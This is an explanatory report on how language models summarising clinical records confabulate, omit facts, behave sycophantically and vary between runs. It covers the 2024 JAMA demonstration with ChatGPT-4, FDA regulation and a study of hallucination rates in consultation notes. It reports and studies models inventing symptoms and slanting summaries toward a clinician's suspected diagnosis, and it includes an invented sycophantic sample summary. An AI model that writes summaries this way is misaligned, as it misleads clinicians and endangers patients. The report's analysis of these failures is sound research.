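# Confabulation, sycophancy and poor reproducibility when language models summarise clinical information

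## What a clinical summary is and how it can go wrong

A clinical summary condenses a patient's record, or a conversation with the patient, into a short account that the next clinician can act on without going through the whole. Doctors and nurses write these summaries every day, and hospitals and clinics now also use large language models to draft them. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The material to be summarised, whether a transcript, a few notes or an entire chart, is the *source*. Most failures are mismatches between the source and the summary, although it is not always easy to decide what counts as a mismatch.

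### Three tasks

The simplest task is writing a note from a consultation. Software called an ambient scribe records and transcribes the visit, and a model rewrites the transcript under the usual headings of complaint, history, examination and plan. The transcript is short, and a reader can check the note against it line by line, but it omits anything that wasn't said aloud. If the doctor listens to a patient's chest without commenting on it, the examination won't appear in the transcript.

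A *hospital course* is the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened during the stay. Writing one is a bigger job because the source is a chart to which many people have contributed over days or weeks. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* that charts can also contain conflicting or incorrect information. A faithful summary may therefore repeat a mistake.

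A discharge summary sets out plans for the patient's future care as well as describing the hospital stay. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) took 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified hospital records from Boston. They used a language model to split the doctors' discharge summaries into single facts and look for each fact in the earlier notes. The model found support for 6,301 of 33,522 facts, or 18.8%. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a model did the checking and required direct support. The doctors presumably had other sources for the remaining facts, since they settle medications and follow-up on the last day, talk to the patient, and draw conclusions that nobody had yet written down. A model given only the earlier notes lacks this information, which limits the summary it can be expected to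 produce.

The third task is summarising a history for a particular question. An anaesthetist wants to know about earlier reactions to anaesthetics and a cardiologist about the heart, so the same chart should give them different summaries. Length is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Croxford's review mentions a model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for many entire histories. The difficulty is choosing what to keep. The question also becomes part of the text the model writes from, along with any assumptions the user has put into it.

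### How a model writes

The model receives the user's instruction and the source as one input. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It then adds that token to the input and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. No step in this basic procedure checks a finished sentence against the source. An early error also affects later words. If the model wrongly writes "heart failure" in the first line, words that fit heart failure become more probable in the second.

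*Temperature* is the setting that controls how freely the model picks less probable tokens. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, give the usual formula. If token $v$ has the score $z_v$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}.$$

Suppose the model has written the name of a drug and has only two possible continuations, "5 mg" with a score of 2 and "10 mg" with a score of 1. (Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.) At a temperature of 1, the model writes "5 mg" about 73% of the time. This rises to 88% at 0.5 and to over 99% at 0.2. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time. This doesn't make the text more accurate. If the dose in the source is 5 mg but "10 mg" has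 the higher score, a model at temperature zero will always choose the wrong dose.

Researchers who want steady output therefore tend to set the temperature at or near zero, as Dua's group did. Some newer models no longer allow this. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* posted an error message in which a GPT-5 model rejected any value but the default of 1. A hospital study run at temperature zero in 2024 may be impossible to repeat exactly on these models.

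### One patient, several failures

In this invented example, the transcript of a consultation contains only the following facts. Mrs Lane, who is 68, tells her doctor that her ankles have been swollen for two weeks. A month ago she started amlodipine, a blood pressure drug, at 5 mg a day. She has no chest pain or breathlessness, and penicillin once gave her a rash. The doctor tells her to stop the amlodipine and come back in two weeks.

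A *confabulation*, which many papers call a hallucination, is a statement in the summary that is presented as fact but that the source does not support. If Mrs Lane's note gives her dose as 10 mg, it contradicts the source. If it says "lungs clear on examination", it adds to the source, because nobody in the transcript mentions her lungs. The distinction goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), which called errors that misrepresent material in the document "intrinsic" and material that the document never introduces "extrinsic". A careful reader can catch the wrong dose by comparing two numbers. The line about the lungs is harder to catch because it could appear in almost any note, which is probably also why a model would produce it. To reject it, the reader has to check the entire source, which takes a few minutes with a transcript but may take an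 hour with a three-week chart.

An addition can also be true, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) observes that correct information from outside the source might even improve a summary. That seems reasonable for general knowledge. A remark that amlodipine often causes swollen ankles would do Mrs Lane no harm. But "lungs clear" would be a confabulation even if it happened to be true, because it reports an examination for which there is no evidence.

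Inferences fall in between. Suppose the note reads "ankle swelling due to amlodipine", but the doctor only stopped the drug and never said it caused the swelling. Under the 2020 paper's definition, anything a reader can infer from the document is not a hallucination, so the phrase would probably pass. It would probably fail under the rule that Dua and colleagues used, where clinical plausibility is not enough. Both rules are defensible, but two studies of the same note can report different numbers of errors because of them.

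In the rest of this report, "confabulation" means any claim that the source does not support, whether or not the error changes from run to run. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off a program's random choices). In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, even though the instructions are identical. A model that put Mrs Lane on 10 mg in every run would not be confabulating in this narrower sense, and the paper's detection method, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, is not designed to catch such consistent errors. Other medical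 papers, including *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), treat "hallucination" and "confabulation" as the same thing.

An *omission* is a clinically relevant fact that is in the source but missing from the summary. Leaving out the penicillin rash is an omission, and possibly a dangerous one. Opinions may differ on whether it is an omission to write that Mrs Lane has to come back "soon" rather than in a fortnight. Croxford and colleagues describe the usual test as whether a medical professional would have included the item, so any count of omissions depends on the professional and the purpose of the summary.

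*Sycophancy* is fitting an answer to what the user seems to believe or want, at the expense of the evidence. Suppose a colleague types, "Summarise Mrs Lane's history of heart failure," when she has no such history. A sound reply would point this out. A sycophantic one might begin "68-year-old woman with heart failure and worsening ankle swelling" and omit that she is not breathless, because that doesn't fit the diagnosis. This summary contains both a confabulation and an omission, but a reader who saw only the text could not tell that the request had caused them. To show sycophancy, an experimenter therefore has to keep the source fixed and change what the user says. The definition includes "at the expense of the evidence" because users are often right, and following their lead can make an answer more accurate. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026)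 describes both effects in its title, though it studied diagnosis rather than summaries.

The two remaining terms apply to more than one summary. *Repeatability* is agreement between outputs when the model, settings and input are the same. If the doctor presses the button twice and the penicillin rash appears in only one of the notes, repeatability is poor. *Reproducibility* is agreement between outputs when stated conditions change, such as when a colleague words the request differently or the clinic moves to another model. Shyr and colleagues take both definitions from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Many papers use "reproducibility" for both, so readers may need to check what an experiment varied.

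Neither property implies accuracy. Shyr's group ran GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model on 608 diagnostic cases, using five prompts and running each combination 100 times. They found no correlation between diagnostic accuracy and either property. This result may not carry over to summaries, since the models were making diagnoses. But the distinction still applies, because ten identical notes with the wrong dose would be perfectly repeatable.

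### How researchers judge a summary

The most trusted way to evaluate a summary is for clinicians to compare it with the source and mark what is wrong. They may answer fixed yes-or-no questions, rate the summary on a scale, count errors, or edit the text until it is acceptable and use the amount of editing as the score. Croxford and colleagues regard human review as the gold standard but note that it is slow and expensive, that reviewers bring their own interpretations, and that many projects develop their own scoring sheet, often with a single reviewer and no check on whether a second would agree.

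Even careful error counts can be hard to compare. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, record inaccuracy and hallucination as separate errors, where others would combine them. Rates also depend on whether the denominator is statements or summaries. A summary with one invented statement among forty has an error rate of 2.5% per statement, but the whole summary counts as one with an error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of this kind, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Different models and tasks must explain part of that range, and differences in counting probably explain a fair amount of the rest.

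Automatic scoring avoids the expense by comparing the summary with a *reference*, usually one that a clinician wrote. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and calculates what fraction of the words belong to it. If the reference for Mrs Lane is "She has no chest pain", the false summary "She has chest pain" matches four of the five reference words and scores twice as high as the true summary "She denies any pain in the chest", which matches only two.

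BERTScore is designed to compare meaning. A smaller language model, BERT, turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context. The score then pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other text and measures how similar the pairs are. This penalises paraphrase less than exact word matching does. But a summary that gets one dose wrong or omits one "no" can still score well, because nearly every other word has a close match.

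Both scores, in their usual form, also leave out the source, a deeper problem that better word matching would not solve. They penalise a model for including a true fact from the chart that the doctor happened to omit, and for leaving out a follow-up plan that could not be inferred from the source. In Dua's study, a summary that reproduced every supported fact in the doctors' versions, and nothing else, would recover only 18.8% of their content. The two models tested fell far below that ceiling, with Llama-3.3-70B missing 4,210 of the 6,301 supported facts and the medically trained Med42-v2-70B missing 3,601. Some of these omissions will be reasonable. ROUGE-L was a poor guide to how well the models recovered supported facts, because for both models it correlated more strongly with overlap on the *unsupported* facts.

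The newest method uses a second language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) defines it as using one model to score another system's output against criteria such as factual accuracy, completeness or safety. A judge model can be given the source to check against, which is an advance on ROUGE-L. In one consultation-note challenge, the organisers had a judge model check each claim in a note separately. The results in *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) show why it helps to count contradictions separately from additions. Two competing systems had almost the same hallucination rate, 0.25% and 0.24% of claims, but one contradicted the source about twice as often as the other (0.55% against 0.27%).

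How much we can trust such tiny percentages depends on the judge. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* describes one that Croxford's group built around PDSQI-9, a nine-part scoring sheet for clinical summaries. The judge was a version of OpenAI's o3-mini. According to the review *Artificial Authority*, its agreement with clinicians was 0.818, where 1 would be perfect, and it scored a summary in 22 seconds, while a physician took about ten minutes.

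Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) report much less encouraging results in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*. They tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own machines, as judges of German clinical texts and compared their verdicts with those of clinical experts. When asked to flag harmful errors in letters to cancer patients, the judges caught between 13% and 90% of them, depending on the model and its instructions. The judge that caught the most also agreed least with the experts overall, which suggests that it raised many false alarms. In comparisons of two discharge summaries, the judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts when the researchers changed only the order, and all six tended to favour the summary written by a model. Results may be better for English text and the best commercial systems. Even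 so, a single high agreement figure can hide the failures that matter most, because most statements in most summaries are fine and easy to agree on.

### What the field measures

*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 30 peer-reviewed studies published from January 2019 to June 2024 that met its criteria. Most of the models in these studies are old, many of them related to BERT, and only seven studies used commercial models, all from OpenAI. The review is therefore a very useful record of research habits, but a poor guide to what current systems can do.

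All 30 studies used existing data, and none examined how summaries were used in actual care. Half used MIMIC, and 17 summarised radiology reports. Only three aimed to generate a hospital course, and the review largely excluded consultation transcripts because it focused on text in the electronic record. Twenty-four studies reported ROUGE scores and seven reported BERTScore. Ten had no human review. Where people reviewed the summaries, they most often read between 2 and 50, and only four studies reported how well the reviewers agreed with one another.

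Six studies sorted the models' errors into types, and four of those counted them. One examined how the errors might affect patients. Two tested a model on data from outside its development set, and none reported an assessment of bias. Bednarczyk and colleagues note that language models can give a different output each time, and they cite a recommendation to evaluate at least 130 documents. However, they don't report in the review's main text how many studies ran the same source through a model twice, or how many tested a request containing a false assumption.

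## One set of hospital documents, several different summaries: the 2024 JAMA demonstration

Confabulation, sycophancy and poor repeatability all appear in a short article by Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan. The medical journal JAMA published it online on January 29, 2024, as a Viewpoint, a type of opinion piece. Much of the article is about regulation. Goodman, who teaches epidemiology at the University of Maryland School of Medicine, also has a law degree.

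EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* quotes Goodman's complaint that existing records are full of "lengthy cut-and-pasted content", and her view that good summaries would have "impressive advantages". But she worried that nobody had set standards for these summaries beyond a general expectation that they be accurate and concise. A chart can be summarised accurately in many ways, and these may lead a reader to different decisions.

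### Three demonstrations with ChatGPT-4

The 2024 JAMA demonstration used ChatGPT-4 on what EHRIntelligence calls a small sample of de-identified clinical documents. Identical prompts run on identical discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) gives two reasons for this poor repeatability: the models are probabilistic, and there is no single correct way to choose and order the facts.

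Setting the temperature to zero would at best remove the randomness. The list of conditions would still be one of many possible lists. If a patient has nine diagnoses and the summary has room for five, there are 126 ways to choose them. Most would be poor, but probably more than one would be defensible.

Goodman and her colleagues also asked for summaries of a hypothetical patient's previous admissions, mentioning a concern about either myocardial infarction (a heart attack) or pneumonia. The summaries differed "in clinically meaningful ways", according to EHRIntelligence. The researchers presented this as an example of sycophancy, and *Say hello to sycophantic summaries and AI hallucinations* (McDonald, 2024) reports that they compared the behaviour to that of an eager personal assistant who tailors answers to the boss's expectations.

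In the remaining example, a chest X-ray report listed chills and a dry cough as the reasons for the X-ray. ChatGPT-4's summary added "fever". The authors described errors like this as closer to "mental glitches" than to "full-blown hallucinations", but the addition was still a confabulation because nothing in the report supported it.

### How one word can complete a diagnosis

A model can easily add the word "fever" to a summary, and the patient may even have had one. "Fever and chills" is a stock phrase in medical writing, so "fever" presumably becomes quite probable once "chills" is in the text.

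According to Healthcare Innovation, the danger is that the extra word, "fever", completes an *illness script*, a clinician's mental picture of who tends to get a disease, how it begins and which symptoms occur together. Experienced doctors make many diagnoses by noticing that a patient fits a script. A dry cough and chills fit pneumonia, but they also fit several other infections. With fever added, the pneumonia script looks complete, and the reader may stop considering alternatives.

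Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, can be written as

$$\frac{P(\text{pneumonia}\mid\text{fever})}{P(\text{other}\mid\text{fever})} = \frac{P(\text{pneumonia})}{P(\text{other})}\times\frac{P(\text{fever}\mid\text{pneumonia})}{P(\text{fever}\mid\text{other})}.$$

Suppose that one in five patients with chills and a dry cough has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4, and that 60% of the patients with pneumonia have a fever, against 30% of the others. A fever then doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. The absence of fever multiplies the original odds by 0.4/0.7, giving a probability of 12.5%. If the summary wrongly reported a fever, a doctor who trusted it would think pneumonia more than two and a half times as likely as it was.

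A doctor with the patient in the room can check an invented fever by taking a temperature, but an invented symptom from an admission two years ago is harder to correct. The harm also depends on what the reader already knows, since "fever" would change little for a patient with confirmed pneumonia. A simple count of errors doesn't measure these differences.

### Relevance and sycophancy

The heart attack and pneumonia summaries should have differed, because a doctor who mentions a concern is partly telling the model what to select. So a difference between the two doesn't by itself prove sycophancy. Whether the model was sycophantic depends on which facts it left out and whether it added any new ones.

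Take an invented patient, Mr Reed, who is 66 and arrives with chest pain and breathlessness. He smokes and takes tablets for high blood pressure. His chart contains two earlier admissions. In March 2023 he had chest pain, but his electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) was normal, and so were two tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. His doctors diagnosed acid reflux. In January 2024 he had pneumonia, which cleared up with antibiotics. The doctor now types, "Summarise his earlier admissions. I'm worried about a heart attack." A sound summary might be:

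> The patient is a smoker with treated high blood pressure. In March 2023, they had chest pain with a normal ECG and two normal troponin tests, and it was diagnosed as acid reflux. In January 2024, they had pneumonia, which resolved with antibiotics.

A sycophantic one might be:

> Smoker with high blood pressure. Admitted in March 2023 with chest pain spreading to the left arm. Admitted again in January 2024.

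The sycophantic version omits the normal tests and the reflux. It also adds left arm pain, which is not in the chart and is a classic sign of a heart attack. Its last sentence is true but doesn't explain the admission, so a worried reader could easily assume it was for more heart trouble.

One way to distinguish selection for relevance from sycophancy is to ask how each fact would change the probability of the diagnosis in question. A summary that selects for relevance keeps the facts that would change it most, in either direction, while a sycophantic summary keeps those that would raise it. Mr Reed's old troponin results are only weak evidence about today's pain, but readers need them to interpret the 2023 admission. The pneumonia belongs in the summary too, because it suggests another explanation for his breathlessness, though a model that interpreted "heart" too literally might omit it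 without being sycophantic.

If the doctor had mentioned pneumonia instead, a sound summary would probably begin with January 2024, add details such as the antibiotic used, and cut the 2023 admission to a phrase. It would be quite different from the sound summary focused on the heart, but the two wouldn't contradict each other.

Emphasis is harder to judge. In the passage McDonald quotes, Goodman and colleagues warn of summaries that "accentuate or otherwise emphasize" facts that fit a clinician's suspicions, and so encourage confirmation bias. This definition is broader than one based on dropped and added facts. A summary could include everything relevant about Mr Reed and still mislead by opening with his smoking and leaving the normal tests until last, though a cardiologist might reasonably want that order. It's not clear that anyone could settle such cases from the text alone, without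 testing whether readers make different decisions.

### What a small sample can establish

These demonstrations show that ChatGPT-4 could write different summaries from the same documents and could invent a symptom, since one example of each is enough.

These examples don't show how often such problems occurred. If the authors had read ten summaries, for instance, and found an invented symptom in one, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%.

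Because identical prompts had already produced different summaries, chance might explain part of the difference between the heart attack and pneumonia versions. To check, an experimenter would have to run each version many times and see whether summaries differ more between the two versions than between runs of the same version. Later researchers have studied repeated runs and pressure from users on a larger scale.

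The demonstrations also lack a human baseline. Two doctors who summarised the same discharge documents might well have listed different conditions. The demonstrations cover only the text of the summaries, so they don't show that any clinician would have treated a patient differently. Goodman acknowledged that the effect of varied summaries on care "requires clinical studies".

### The argument about device regulation

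In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions, provided that it meets four conditions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the maker must intend the software to:

- work without analysing medical images or signals, such as the waveform of an ECG;
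- display, analyse or print medical information;
- support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or make recommendations about them;
- let the professional review the basis of any recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

A program that summarises written notes can plausibly meet all four criteria. It works from text, the text is medical information, the reader is a clinician who makes the decision, and that clinician can check the summary against the chart. Goodman and her colleagues therefore argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance, issued two months before ChatGPT, was an unintentional "roadmap" for avoiding regulation. They wrote that even sophisticated summarisers would not clearly be devices, because they produce general language instead of specific predictions or numerical estimates of disease.

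The 2022 text, reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, supports their reading. The FDA listed "patient data reports and summaries", such as discharge papers, among its examples of functions that would meet the condition about supporting decisions. Software that gave a risk score, or stated that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, would fail it. A program that gave Mr Reed a 40% risk of a heart attack would therefore fail, but one that arranged his history to suggest a heart attack might pass, even though the reader could end up believing the same thing.

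The case for exempting summarisers seems weakest on independent review. To discover that "fever" was invented, the reader would have to open the X-ray report, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary. The FDA's own guidance warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and says it gets worse when decisions are urgent.

Goodman and her colleagues called for comprehensive standards for summaries, including tests for sycophancy and for small but clinically important errors. They wanted people outside the large technology companies to help write these standards. They also called for clinical testing of the benefits and harms of summarisers before they become widely available, although McDonald says it is unclear how this would be done.

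Finally, they proposed that the FDA clarify in advance when an open-ended prompt turns a summariser into a device. Their example was "summarize my patient's history relevant to the risk of heart failure", which is worded as a request for a summary but is in effect a request for a risk assessment. They conceded that the FDA would lack clear authority over most summarisers without a new law from Congress, so they were relying on clearer guidance and voluntary action by the industry.

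### What the FDA has done since

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* is a discussion paper for a November 2024 advisory committee and is explicitly not policy. It describes a product that is meant to summarise a patient's conversation with a health professional but might hallucinate a diagnosis nobody had raised. The user would then receive something closer to diagnostic software than the summary the maker intended. Yet the paper also gives clinical documentation as an example of an administrative function, and software solely for administrative support is generally not a device.

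The FDA revised its decision support guidance on January 6, 2026, and replaced that version on January 29 with a minor correction. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law. These are the examples closest to clinical summaries:

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Gathers possible care instructions, medication needs and follow-up to help a clinician assemble discharge papers | Not a device, if the clinician can independently review the basis |
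| Drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings, with a diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to review and finalise | The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements |
| Does the same but also analyses the image | Device |
| Uses ECG reports and heart enzyme results from the record to identify patients who may be having a heart attack | Device |

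"Patient data reports and summaries" remain on the list of acceptable functions, but neither detailed example under that heading is a narrative of a hospital stay. The more notable change is in radiology. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey reports that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute considers two of the new use cases a reversal of the FDA's 2022 position.

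The guidance is ambiguous about the heart failure prompt. It drops the 2022 remark about risk scores and "may exhibit signs", and the FDA now also intends not to regulate some software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from facts such as smoking and blood pressure. But the FDA still treats predictions for the next 24 hours as a device function, along with predictions of hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate. It doesn't explain how it would classify a clinician's free-text request for a summary, the clarification Goodman and her colleagues had asked for.

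The guidance also doesn't mention language models or require tests for sycophancy. Its one reference to artificial intelligence is in a list of methods that a developer might have to describe to users. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the FDA's view of the full range of documentation tools remains unclear. If the agency regards a tool as administrative, the four conditions don't apply to it.

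Mr Reed's doctor could run into this uncertainty with a single prompt. A reply that lists his earlier admissions and test results looks like an ordinary summary, but if it adds that his latest results suggest a heart attack, it looks much more like the heart attack software that the FDA regulates. The same program might write either, depending on how the doctor words the request, and its answer might also change from one run to the next.

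## Counting invented sentences in consultation notes

Estimating how often a model invents details requires checking a large number of notes against their sources. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to do this. The doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 consultation notes and found that 191, or 1.47%, contained something the transcript didn't support.

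### How the study worked

The transcripts came from PriMock57, a public set of 57 mock primary care consultations. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) describes how clinicians acted them out from case cards, each for about ten minutes. Asgari's group ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Many of these notes must cover the same visits, since there were only 57 consultations.

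The study used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 with the temperature set to zero. The researchers changed the prompt or the steps around it between experiments. In each experiment, the model wrote only one note per transcript, so the study doesn't show whether errors change when the same experiment is repeated.

Two doctors then checked each sentence of every note for support in the transcript, using software that highlighted the closest matches. They also checked each transcript sentence against the note and marked omissions. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. If the two doctors disagreed, a senior clinician with over 20 years' experience decided.

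The paper's main text doesn't report how often they disagreed. In Moramarco's study, five GPs checked the same notes and their error counts matched poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the lowest value usually considered acceptable, their agreement was 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions.

Finally, Asgari's group graded the major errors for risk, using a grid adapted from medical device safety. The grid scores each error from 1 to 5 based on how likely it is and how badly it could hurt someone. An error that could kill one patient scores 2 if it is very rare and 3 if it appears in 10% to 60% of notes.

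All the authors worked for TORTUS AI, a British company that sells an ambient scribe, and one, Dom Pimenta, is its chief executive. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4, but the baseline prompts came from TORTUS's product. Company clinicians settled disagreements, and Pimenta and Asgari reviewed all the labels and scored the harm. The paper discloses the employment but states that the authors have no competing interests, which is hard to accept. *CREOLA*, a page on TORTUS's website, presents the same work as the foundation of its scribe's safety checks. Outside doctors did the first round of labelling, and the company published an experiment that went badly, but an independent adjudicator would have made the numbers easier to trust.

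### What the doctors found

Asgari and colleagues sorted the 191 invented sentences into four types. The examples below come from the supplement to a preprint they posted in September 2024.

| Type | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: the transcript contains no evidence for the statement | 82 | An urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had mentioned |
| Negation: the note denies a relevant fact | 56 | "No other significant symptoms", for a patient who had reported tiredness and feeling hot |
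| Contextual: the note mixes up separate topics | 33 | Mould and dust in the patient's home become hazards at work |
| Causality: the note supplies a cause that nobody had given | 20 | Chest pain "possibly stress related", when the doctor had not linked it to stress |

The types can overlap. One sentence in the supplement, about a chronic cough "possibly exacerbated by smoking", is listed both as a fabrication and as assumed causality. The mix of types seems to depend on the task. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a Japanese hospital applied the same scheme to discharge summaries and found that 12 of the 19 errors were contextual and none were negations.

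The doctors judged 84 of the 191 invented sentences (44%) to be major. Major inventions were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These figures are probably shares of all 191 sentences, since they add up to only 37%. Errors in the plan are worrying because colleagues may act on them directly. For example, a GP who reads an invented statement that a patient has gone to the emergency department may not arrange any other care.

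Omissions were far more common than invented sentences, averaging 3.8 per note against 0.42. The doctors marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as wrongly left out, and judged 286 of those (17%) to be major. One note about a patient with chest pain didn't mention that the patient smoked two packs a day. The per-note averages are a fairer comparison than the paper's, which sets the 3.45% beside the 1.47%. The 3.45% is a share of transcript sentences, which include greetings and small talk, while the 1.47% is a share of note sentences.

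Asgari and colleagues conclude that confabulations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. That's true of a single error, because a larger share of confabulations were major. But the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major confabulations, so a hospital that screened only for confabulations would miss most of the major errors.

### Changing the prompt

The error counts varied widely between experiments, each with 25 notes:

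| Experiment | Confabulations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: prompt with a template and style rules | 9 | 24 | 114 |
| 8: revised template and style rules | 8 | 10 | 74 |
| 5: model lists the facts first, then writes the note | 54 | 47 | 188 |
| 6: output as structured data for a patient record | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| 11: structured data with revised instructions | 3 | 0 | 54 |

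The prompt in Experiment 3 warned the model that every decision was a matter of life or death. The prompt in Experiment 8 dropped the warning and asked the model to record all important negative findings and mark each problem as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown. The authors report that major confabulations fell by 75%, but the count was small, falling from four to one. If the two prompts were equally likely to cause major confabulations, five errors would split at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. Minor confabulations rose from five to seven. Omissions fell from 138 to 84, which is much harder to attribute to chance, but the researchers changed too many things between the two prompts to tell which of them helped.

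Experiment 5 produced six times as many confabulations as Experiment 3, even though breaking the conversation into short facts before writing sounds like a sensible precaution. Presumably a fact lost or distorted in the first step is hard to recover in the second. The researchers judged the result too poor to be worth a safety assessment.

The best results may also be too optimistic, because the researchers refined their prompts on the same consultations they used for testing. Some of the errors might return with new patients. The sample was small, so even with no major omissions in 25 notes, the true rate could be as high as about one note in nine.

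Asgari and colleagues also suggest that their best prompts outperform doctors. They compare their results with Moramarco's study, where the consulting doctors' notes averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions. Experiment 8 had 0.3 and 3.4, and Experiment 11 had 0.1 and 2.2. However, Moramarco's reviewers listened to the recordings, looked only at the part of the note that records what the patient reports, and followed different instructions. Their lead clinician rechecked two of the doctors' notes and found that the supposed errors in one were conditions the doctor had inferred.

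Experiment 17 is a closer comparison, in which TORTUS's own clinicians wrote notes from transcripts. They invented slightly more than the model but left out less, which looks like a trade-off.

Experiment 17 also makes the headline figure harder to interpret. According to the paper, GPT-4 wrote all 450 notes from PriMock transcripts, but the paper's list of the 18 experiments includes the clinicians' notes, a test on a different dataset, and one that started from a note already full of errors. So 1.47% is an average over good prompts, bad prompts and some special cases, not the error rate of any system a doctor would use.

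### From a sentence to a whole note

Doctors sign notes, not sentences. If each sentence has a probability $p$ of containing an invention, and the errors are independent, then a note with $n$ sentences has at least one with probability

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of sentences are invented, a 40-sentence note has a 33% chance of containing at least one, since $1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33$. At the study's rate of 1.47%, the chance is 45%. The study's notes averaged 29 sentences, which lowers the chance to 35%. The rate for major errors alone is 0.65% per sentence, so about one in six notes of that length would contain one.

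The errors probably aren't independent, though. A muddled conversation gives the model many chances to go wrong, and a wrong diagnosis in the assessment is likely to lead to a wrong treatment in the plan. Clustering doesn't change the average of 0.42 invented sentences per note, but it puts them in fewer notes. If no note had more than one, 191 of the 450 notes (42%) would be affected. If they always came in fours, 48 notes (11%) would be affected, so the doctor would see flawed notes less often but each would be worse.

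The study's data show some clustering. Experiment 5 accounts for 54 of the 191 confabulations, in just 25 notes. If we assume all notes are the same length and apply the formula separately to those 25 and the other 425, the estimated share of notes affected falls from 35% to 31%. Clustering within each group would lower the estimate further.

TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell*, an undated company article, allows a rough check, because it gives both the average number of invented claims and the share of affected notes for four scribes. The company ran all of them on 50 GP consultations. The third column shows what independence would predict, using $1 - e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the average per note. (The earlier formula comes very close to this when a note has many sentences and errors are rare.)

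| Scribe | Invented claims per note | Notes affected, if independent | Notes affected, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabla | 1.00 | 63% | 64% |
| Heidi | 0.66 | 48% | 34% |
| Tandem | 0.38 | 32% | 26% |
| TORTUS | 0.18 | 16% | 14% |

Heidi's errors seem to cluster, unlike Nabla's. With 50 notes each, the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The simple formula therefore gives a reasonable first estimate, though it tends to be a little high. However, the table is a poor basis for ranking the products because TORTUS set up the test, used automated detection, and entered its own scribe with an automatic correction step switched on.

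According to the same article, about two-thirds of the notes in TORTUS's everyday use contained at least one flagged claim before correction, nearly double the 35% that the 2025 study implies. Real consultations may be messier than acted ones, but an automated detector may also flag statements that a doctor would accept.

### Inference or invention

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (April 2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that overly literal checking greatly inflates error rates. Their paper examines SOAP notes, which have four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the doctor finds), assessment and plan. They point out that a doctor writing an assessment is supposed to interpret what the patient said, and that a literal checker will count this interpretation as invention.

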